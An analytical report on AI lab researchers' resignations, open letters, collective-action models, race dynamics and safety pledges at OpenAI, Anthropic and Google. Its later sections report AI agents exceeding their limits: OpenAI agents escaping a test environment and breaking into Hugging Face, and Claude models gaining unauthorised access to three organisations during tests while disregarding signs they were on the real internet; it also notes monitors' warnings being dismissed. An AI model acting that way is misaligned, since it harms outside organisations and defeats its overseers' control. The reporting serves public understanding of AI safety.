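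The clearest wave of departures among safety researchers was at OpenAI. In 2023 the company created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

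In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had given up individually rather than acting together. The group lost about 14 of its 30 members in well under a year, while SignalFire estimates that OpenAI lost about a third of its staff over two years. This difference only weakly supports the assumption that cautious people leave faster, because the count is one critic's estimate of a small group, in a year that began soon after the board had fired and reinstated Altman.

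People also left for different reasons. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment research, and said lack of support was not his reason for leaving. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for powerful AI, left in October because he wanted to publish more freely, although he also thought no frontier lab was ready. A count of departures can't show how many people left in protest. Leike also joined Anthropic, so another lab gained some of the researchers OpenAI lost.

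### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, had not worked on a safety team. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. In Schneider's terms, that reputation may have attracted a cautious researcher and then given him a standard that he thought the company failed to meet.

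Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he resigned after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He still had equity in OpenAI. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* contrasted him with earlier critics, reporting that most of them had cashed out their stock first. Mills, whose interview was NDTV's source, had only presumed that the critics' stock had vested. Giving up the money makes it easier to believe that Coxon was sincere, but it doesn't show that his assessment of the danger was right.

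In public posts, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to. His resignation is therefore evidence of how one insider judged the industry's direction, but not an example of Anthropic rejecting a safer design.

### Whether to join, stay or leave

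Coxon also said his former colleagues at Anthropic stayed because they felt obliged to build the technology themselves. In his account, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish translation, they understand the risks but believe no other company will behave responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble that requires extraordinary confidence that there is no better option. He thought coordination between American labs had become more realistic, and urged researchers to use this opportunity to demand different conditions. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* adds that he thought even a temporary halt to improving models might be necessary.

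Some people who share Coxon's fears work at Anthropic anyway. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in November 2025 why he was joining Anthropic to help shape the character of its model, Claude, even though he thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

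In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued more generally that even at a company that mostly ignores the risk of losing control of its AI, about ten concerned employees could introduce safeguards if these required few resources and caused colleagues little trouble. By this reasoning, a few cautious people may be enough to get a simple inspection done, but they would find it harder to get three weeks for B.

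Others think some labs do not deserve such help. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, to remove OpenAI from its job board. He argued that the company's conduct, including its treatment of departing staff, showed it could not be trusted. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI jobs in safety and security that it thought could do a lot of good. Leike's move to Anthropic was a compromise between these positions, since he left one lab over its priorities but continued his research at another.

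The disagreement about resigning is partly due to differences between jobs. A pretraining researcher mainly makes models more capable, so when a cautious one leaves, the lab loses capability work and any influence that person had on design. When an alignment researcher leaves, the lab loses safety work. Coxon's and Hubinger's decisions may therefore both be reasonable, even if they agree about the danger. Whether a researcher should resign also depends on who would fill the vacancy.

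When to resign is harder to settle. A researcher who stays can still resign later, perhaps over a specific decision, but usually can't return after resigning. Waiting is also risky, because more equity is at stake each year and someone who has spent years building a system has a growing motive to believe it is safe.

Labs could test whether this happens by asking new recruits how long a delay they would accept for a safer design, then repeating the question every year and when people leave. If the cautious recruits left but those who stayed kept their views, attrition would be the main problem. If those who stayed became less cautious, joining would be riskier for a cautious person than it looks. To measure insiders' influence, labs would also have to record which safer designs staff proposed and what happened to those proposals, and compare teams before and after a cautious member left.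 They could judge the effect of a public resignation by whether the remaining staff raised more concerns afterwards and whether managers acted on them.

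## Collective refusal and open letters

Anthropic lost one researcher when Jacob Coxon resigned. If 300 researchers at a lab refused on the same day to release a model without a full inspection, managers would have to negotiate with them. Joint refusals are rare even where many people privately favour them, because refusing alone is much riskier than being one of 300.

By the earlier rule, a researcher speaks up only if the chance of success (q) times the researcher's concern (m) exceeds the personal downside (k). Suppose m = 6. Acting alone, the researcher has a 5% chance of success and a downside of 2, so qm is 0.3, which is less than k. If 299 colleagues act as well, the chance of success might be 40% and the downside 0.5, since the lab would struggle to fire them all. Then qm is 2.4, and joining looks worthwhile.

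But the other 299 would have almost the same chance of success without this researcher. Someone who cared only about the result could let the others take the risk, which social scientists call free riding. Macy and Evtushenko list free riding and the fear of social disapproval among the usual obstacles to collective behaviour. People who join a large protest probably also have another reason, such as wanting to have taken part or not wanting to let colleagues down.

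### Granovetter's thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assigned each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model also applied to strikes, and he expected untenured teachers to have higher strike thresholds than tenured ones. At an AI lab, a researcher with a lot of unvested equity would probably have a higher threshold than a colleague whose shares have vested.

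His best-known example, applied to an open letter, has 100 researchers with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The researcher with threshold 0 is willing to sign alone, and that signature is enough for the one with threshold 1. Two signatures are enough for the one with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 sign. If the researcher with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first researcher would still sign, but nobody would be willing to sign second, and the letter would end with a single signature.

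A survey of the two labs would find almost no difference between them, yet an outsider would think the first was full of rebels and the second had one troublemaker among 99 contented employees. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what their group does. Silence in a lab is therefore weak evidence that its researchers are happy with design A.

His general rule is

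r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when F(r) = r. The spread of thresholds can matter as much as their average. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a normal distribution with an average of 25, the rule gives about 4 participants when the standard deviation is 12 and practically everyone when it is 13. Managers could see no protest for years and then face nearly the whole staff, although average opinion had hardly moved.

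The model assumes that thresholds are fixed and that nobody acts on impulse. In the group that stopped at one signature, a single impulsive signer would set off the rest. Nobody has measured AI researchers' thresholds, so the model can't predict a protest among them, though it can explain why protests are hard to predict.

### Pledges, published counts and anonymous signing

Organisers can change the outcome without changing anyone's opinion of the issue. The table shows this for the same 100 researchers.

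| Thresholds | How people sign | Final number of signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | Organisers publish an accurate count | 100 |
| 0 to 99 | Each person hears about only half of the signatures | 1 |
| One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | Organisers publish an accurate count | 1 |
| One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | Names stay secret until 50 people have pledged | 100 |
| One threshold raised from 1 to 2 | Anonymity lowers every threshold above 0 by 1 | 100 |

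Publishing the number of signatures helps when people don't know how many others have signed. But a low number can do harm by showing everyone that support is weak, much as figures on how little safety work labs do can discourage more of it. Organisers therefore often collect names privately before publishing anything.

A conditional pledge solves this problem. In the fourth row, anyone with a threshold of up to 49 can safely pledge, because the letter will never appear with fewer than 49 other names on it. Exactly 50 people qualify, so the organisers publish the letter and everyone else follows. Researchers could use the same method for a design choice. Each would promise to withhold approval from design A until someone had fully inspected it, but the promise would take effect only when 30 colleagues had made it too.

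However, people may not keep such promises. The Free State Project, an American libertarian movement, asked people to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th pledge. It reached that number in 2016, but five years later far fewer than 20,000 had moved. Withholding approval from a model is easier than moving to another state, but it puts a job at risk.

Anonymity lowers the threshold for signing an open letter by making retaliation harder. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) describes a warning about the company's approach to AI whose signatories all withheld their names. Six of the 13 people behind the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter also withheld theirs. But readers can't tell whether anonymous signatories are senior, or even real. When Google and OpenAI employees published a letter about military AI in February 2026, about half of the first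 450 signatories were anonymous, but all were verified as current employees, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Verification still doesn't show colleagues whether someone they respect has signed, and some may be waiting for that before they sign.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In March 2018, news reports revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In April, about 3,000 employees signed an open letter asking Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. Several people resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

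The staff can take much of the credit for Google's decision on Maven. Gizmodo reported at the time that Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The staff got only part of what they wanted on the wider policy, since Google said it would continue to work with the military in other areas. Their influence is less clear on Google's decision that October to drop out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract. Google cited its new principles but also said that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

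*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how fifty researchers announced in April 2018 that they would boycott all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon stated that it would not work on such weapons. It also denied ever having planned to, so the boycott may have produced a public commitment without changing anyone's research.

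In February 2025, Google removed its promise on weapons from its published principles, less than seven years after making it. The executives who explained the change wrote about global competition for leadership in AI. Because Google had written the principles itself, it could change them without asking the people whose protest had led to them. Staff would have had to organise again, under worse conditions, to keep what they had won. Belfield reports that two anonymous employees made a similar complaint in 2018, calling this kind of organising "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" when colleagues were already protesting against another project, a censored search engine for China.

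### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

The most powerful staff letter in the industry so far sought to reinstate a chief executive, not to stop a project. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

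Conditions for signing were close to ideal. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised jobs to everyone who left, so employees risked little by threatening to leave. The number of signatures was public and rose quickly. By the time nine in ten had signed, not signing made an employee stand out. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed.

Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, so the staff do not deserve all the credit. Many employees had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Some may have signed mainly to save that sale, others out of loyalty or because they thought the board had acted badly.

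The board did not give safety as its reason for the dismissal, so signing the letter did not mean opposing safety. But OpenAI had set up the board to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and the staff showed that the board could not remove a popular chief executive. Directors who want to delay a profitable model against the chief executive's wishes now have reason to fear a similar revolt. Granovetter's model applies whatever the group wants, so making it easier for researchers to act together will help cautious researchers only if there are enough of them.

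### Staff letters on military AI in 2026

In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to permit domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their own leaders to refuse as well. They accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the others would give in. *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) quotes their answer: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." Their reasoning is close to Granovetter's.

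The letter had just over 200 signatures when Axios published *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by early March, according to Fortune (2026). Staff from rival companies also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. OpenAI nevertheless agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. By then customers were boycotting ChatGPT and at least one senior employee had resigned, so nobody can tell how much the letter contributed.

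The result was clearer at Google. On 27 April, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed a classified contract the same day, The Decoder reported. Signatures later rose to around a thousand, but Google told staff that it worked with the military "proudly". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He later resigned, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

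The 2026 protest differed from the 2018 protest over Maven in more than size. About 3.5% of Google's workforce had signed the 2018 letter, while a thousand people were only about 0.5% of its parent company's workforce in 2026. The new demand was also much larger. The Next Web observed that the 2018 dispute concerned one contract for one programme, whereas the new one concerned all of Google's AI. The consequences of refusing were also easy to see, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered its contractors to stop using the company's products.

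Some DeepMind employees in Britain have since tried to obtain formal rights. In a May 2026 vote among union members, 98% of voters supported asking Google to recognise two unions, which would represent about 1,000 staff. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) lists their demands, which include restoring the weapons pledge, creating an independent ethics body and giving each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google replied that the request was at an early stage and that it valued dialogue with employees.

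A right to refuse would help a researcher who prefers design B more than another open letter would. It would make it easier to refuse alone, so fewer people would need to wait for others. But unless many people used the right at once, a manager could still give the work to a colleague who had no objection.

### Whether AI workers still have bargaining power

In 2019, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were scarce. Belfield opened his paper with this remark. He defined bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own, and examined five factors that affect it.

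| Influence on bargaining power | Belfield's assessment in 2020 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Consumer products need constant upkeep, and their makers fear bad publicity | Altman apologised amid a boycott of ChatGPT, but Google kept its contract |
| Structure of bargaining | Favours employers, because few staff have unions and many have signed non-disclosure agreements | Google has closed many internal mailing lists, and DeepMind staff are seeking union recognition |
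| Skills | Companies can't easily replace AI staff | Still true of leading researchers, less so of other engineers |
| Supply and demand | Demand exceeds supply, but supply is growing | Very high pay for a few people, alongside layoffs across the technology sector |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong | Large letters, but disagreement over what to demand |

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes interviews with current and former Google employees who thought they had lost much of their influence. They blamed cost-cutting, layoffs and their employers' hope that AI would replace engineers. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, said Google had also shut down its internal social network, which made organising harder. One DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the new contract. In Granovetter's terms,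 those colleagues couldn't react to the number of people who had already joined a protest, because they didn't see it.

These views come from people on the losing side, but the pay figures in the previous section suggest that leading researchers, at least, are still hard to replace. Belfield cited a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Most of them gave up less money by leaving than a frontier researcher with unvested equity would today.

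Belfield also treated employees as one of three players, along with managers and the government, who must agree before a country's leading companies can build military AI. That gives employees a veto only if the government can't find another supplier. By May 2026, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms like those Anthropic rejected.

Staff probably have more power over designs than over contracts. An executive can sign a Pentagon contract without asking any engineer, but can't finish a design if the people who understand it stop work. Staff haven't tested this power through any of the letters, because their demands concerned customers, executives and government policy rather than how a team should build a model.

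### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest letter from frontier lab employees, appeared on 28 July 2026. It had more than 1,100 signatories from nearly a dozen companies at its launch, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, a problem that staff at a single lab can't solve by protesting to their managers.

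This modest request was easy to sign. Mowshowitz noted that people could support preparing for a slowdown even if they thought it was too early to slow down, and that the wording did not commit them to a particular view of the dangers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found clear disagreement in the signatories' comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. The number of signatures therefore overstates agreement on what to do next.

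Several employers supported their staff's request from the start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea as companies, while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Endorsing it committed the companies to little, because the request went to the government and set no limit on their next models.

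The letter may not have changed the companies' minds, either. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day the letter was published, Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he felt the breach "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The breach probably explains part of both the support for the letter and the companies' response to it.

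### What followed the July letter

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation became public, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators to work inside the labs, coordination within the industry and global cooperation, and wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the first measure, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would too. Amodei had signed the July letter himself, so the essay was not a concession to it. But the letter may have made his position safer to take, because he knew that over a thousand people in the industry, including senior figures at rival companies, had publicly supported something similar.

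On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, the executives promised to "self-police". Those who signed the July letter had asked for an international effort with government support and for tools to control the pace of the whole industry. The accord is national, and no court can enforce it. It came after two months of security incidents, resignations and political pressure, so its timing is weak evidence of the letter's influence.

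At about the same time, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment. Their open letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the firings had made colleagues afraid to speak. It also says that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the July letter and that Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing". KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it agreed with their recommendations. The three called the stated reason for the firings a pretext.

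There is no evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for signing. But the dispute, like Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal, may have made colleagues more cautious and so less willing to sign the next letter.

The companies have partly kept their promises while continuing to compete. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* described OpenAI's new outside evaluators as "somewhat embedded" and listed new frontier models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits across the industry, and Altman supported him. Freedom Bunker's sceptical *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) reproduces Altman's post, in which he hoped the field could agree on them. Neither man announced a limit that OpenAI would adopt on its own.

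Two days later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported the concerns of more than two dozen sources. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, explains that some of them thought people would always be able to control the models, while others wanted to halt all new training. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back a release even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had recently gone public, and its shares fell below their initial price that day, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*. The report may not have caused the fall, but staff who own shares will have noticed that a public warning could cost them money.

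In July, more than a thousand people signed a request that their employers welcomed. Those who wanted their employers to stop training spoke anonymously in November, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues agree. A conditional pledge that kept names secret until several hundred people had joined would be a fairly safe way to find out.

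## Competition, replaceability and other limits on individual motivation

If several hundred researchers at one lab joined such a pledge and management agreed to stop training, competing labs could carry on and might soon release a stronger model that nobody had inspected properly. Competition is one reason why researchers who want safer systems may not get them. There are other reasons too: other people can take over work that researchers refuse, researchers may not know how to make a system safe, and AI now makes some of the decisions that they used to make.

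### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of N teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team does not care who wins, and 1 if losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

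In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose all teams choose the same s, and one of them lowers it by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/N chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs ε/N. No team has a reason to change its precautions when the gain equals the cost, which gives

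s = μ/(eN)

If μ is at least eN, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster for a few cases, calculated from their formulas.

| Teams (N) | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
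|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. A larger μ makes it less likely, because skimping on safety then has less effect on who wins. Surprisingly, information about capabilities also increases the danger. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a team that knows it is 0.2 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of just 0.2. Frontier labs publish benchmark scores, so they are probably closer to this case than to complete ignorance.

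All the teams in this model want to avoid a disaster and still take risks. Their attitudes matter, since a team's enmity, e, measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster, and a team that becomes more worried about disasters has a lower e. But in the public version, the leader's safety depends on the second team's enmity, which determines how much risk that team would take to overtake the leader. A leading lab that insists on winning can therefore be only as careful as its closest rival's attitude allows, however conscientious its own researchers are.

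The percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and assumes a single race with one winner where every precaution slows development.

### When competitors can cooperate

The best reply to the race model is that companies can change the payoffs. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked when companies would do so. They noted that drug companies also gain from being early, yet don't generally race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability, industry rules and customers penalize drug companies for unsafe products. These pressures are weaker in AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

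A company can sometimes do better by entering later, because it can learn from the leader's research and from how customers and regulators react. Askell and colleagues chose to analyse the more pessimistic case, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Companies may then face a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to do better by being careless. This example uses invented payoffs for one lab.

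| | Competitor is careful | Competitor is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 6 | 0 |
| Lab is careless | 7 | 2 |

If p is the probability that the competitor will be careful, the lab expects 6p from being careful and 7p + 2(1 − p) from being careless, which is always larger. But suppose customers leave a careless lab whenever they can find a careful one, so that the 7 becomes a 4. The lab then does better by being careful if p is above one half. If a careful lab also kept some business when its competitor was careless, so that the 0 became a 1, p would only need to be above one third.

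The example shows three of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identified as making cooperation more likely: trust, a smaller advantage from being the only careless company, and a smaller loss from being the only careful one. The other two are a larger gain when all companies are careful and a larger loss when all are careless. Repeated dealings also help, because a company can respond to what its competitor did last time. Companies that cooperate on safety can still compete over everything else.

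Someone still has to check that the parties to an agreement comply with it. The American nuclear industry inspects its own plants through an industry body, and this has generally worked better than a similar scheme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful penalties.

Companies can't easily earn trust with words alone. Rosenstock (2023) pointed out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that a company can send an easy signal, such as publishing a list of ethical principles, without changing what it does. A signal that requires a large sacrifice is more convincing, but a company that sends it may be unable to compete. Letting outside evaluators into a lab probably falls between the two. Researchers can also build trust between labs by signing joint letters with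 staff at other companies, which show each lab that people at the others share its concerns.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Competition has shaped what Anthropic promises in its safety policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached certain levels of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped that commitment. The company reasoned that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

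Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk and it has not yet done so. The first condition fits the race model, where a lead leaves room for safety. Under the second, Anthropic would act like the lab in the payoff example, which is careful if it expects others to be. Neither promise applies if several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety.

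Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited two reasons for the change: a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Critics can reasonably ask how much of this the company could have foreseen in 2023.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that other companies may now weaken their own promises. But an earlier version of the policy already contained a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. They also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

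Competitors can also copy each other's precautions. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted such policies. Labs can also still stop on their own. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic made explicit that it is free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

OpenAI did pause some training that summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI said separately that many other jobs involving its Astra models would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks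 first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign, but the article warned that market pressure would affect how long such efforts lasted.

Two weeks is close to the three weeks design B requires, so competition evidently doesn't rule out delays of that length. However, OpenAI paused after a public breach, when continuing would also have hurt the company. A team that prefers B to an apparently harmless A has no such event to justify the delay.

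### Whether someone else would do the work

Anthropic's argument about pausing has a counterpart for individuals. Researchers may think that refusing a task only hands it to somebody else. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given researcher refused or left. Suppose a refusal prevents harm h if nobody takes over, and a substitute does the same work with probability q. The expected effect of refusing is then

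(1 − q)h

Suppose a task would cause 100 units of harm (h = 100), and each other person who could do it would independently accept with a probability of 20%. If the skill is common and 20 other people are available, the chance that at least one of them accepts (q) is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, so one person's refusal prevents only about 1 unit of harm. If the skill is scarce and only two others could do the task, q is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and the refusal prevents 64 units. Leading AI researchers are probably closer to the second case, but nobody has measured q for them.

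A substitute may also do the work later, or less carefully. Let d be the harm that a delay prevents and g the extra harm from a less careful substitute. The effect of refusing becomes

(1 − q)h + q(d − g)

With d = 3 and g = 10, the scarce expert's refusal still prevents about 61 units of harm, but the refusal of the person with the common skill now causes about 6 units. The second result is the argument for cautious people to stay in their jobs. It depends on g being real, meaning that the researcher would actually build something safer than the substitute would, and not just have more misgivings about building the same thing.

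Setting an example can matter more than delay. Suppose one person's refusal lowers the chance that each of the other 20 accepts from 20% to 10%. Leaving d and g aside, q drops to 88%, and the refusal prevents about 12 units of harm instead of 1. If all 21 people instead accept the work because they believe someone else would do it, each will seem to have been right. A researcher who wants to keep a well-paid job also has a motive to overestimate q.

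The calculation leaves out the view that taking part in something wrong is bad in itself, whatever others do. The more honest participants in the Swiss experiment on harmful work seemed to hold that view.

Replaceability is also a weaker objection in the choice between A and B, because the company will have a model either way. The researcher's contribution depends on which design the team would have chosen with someone else in the post. If a substitute would have let A go ahead, the researcher who gets B built deserves credit for the whole difference between the two designs, even if the company could have filled the post in a day. But a new safety researcher adds little if the next applicant would have done the same work equally well.

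### Good intentions and misconfigured tests

A researcher with no competitors and no possible substitute can still build an unsafe system by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up of an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admitted that the company had largely relied on that set-up as its only layer of defence. Neither account suggests that anyone involved wanted to take a risk with other people's systems.

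Anthropic also had trouble working out what had happened. Its first search of the test records missed a fourth incident, from January. At first it saw the incidents more as operational failures than as faults in the models, but it later concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. Its tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe, and it could not find a single root cause in the training. A researcher who wanted to prevent the incidents with a safer design would not have known which design to choose.

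Biological risk raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic said in February that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, either. Laboratory studies could provide more evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

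People may not apply a useful method even when one exists. The engineers who received guidance on correcting biased data, for example, mostly ignored it. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them.

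Management could deal with this in ways an individual could not. In April, Anthropic paused all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. The same month, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

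After the July disclosure, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covered these pauses together with the staff moves, which had started in April, before Anthropic knew of the incidents. Fortune (2026) also reported the April start. The joint coverage could wrongly suggest that the incidents prompted the staff moves as well as the pauses.

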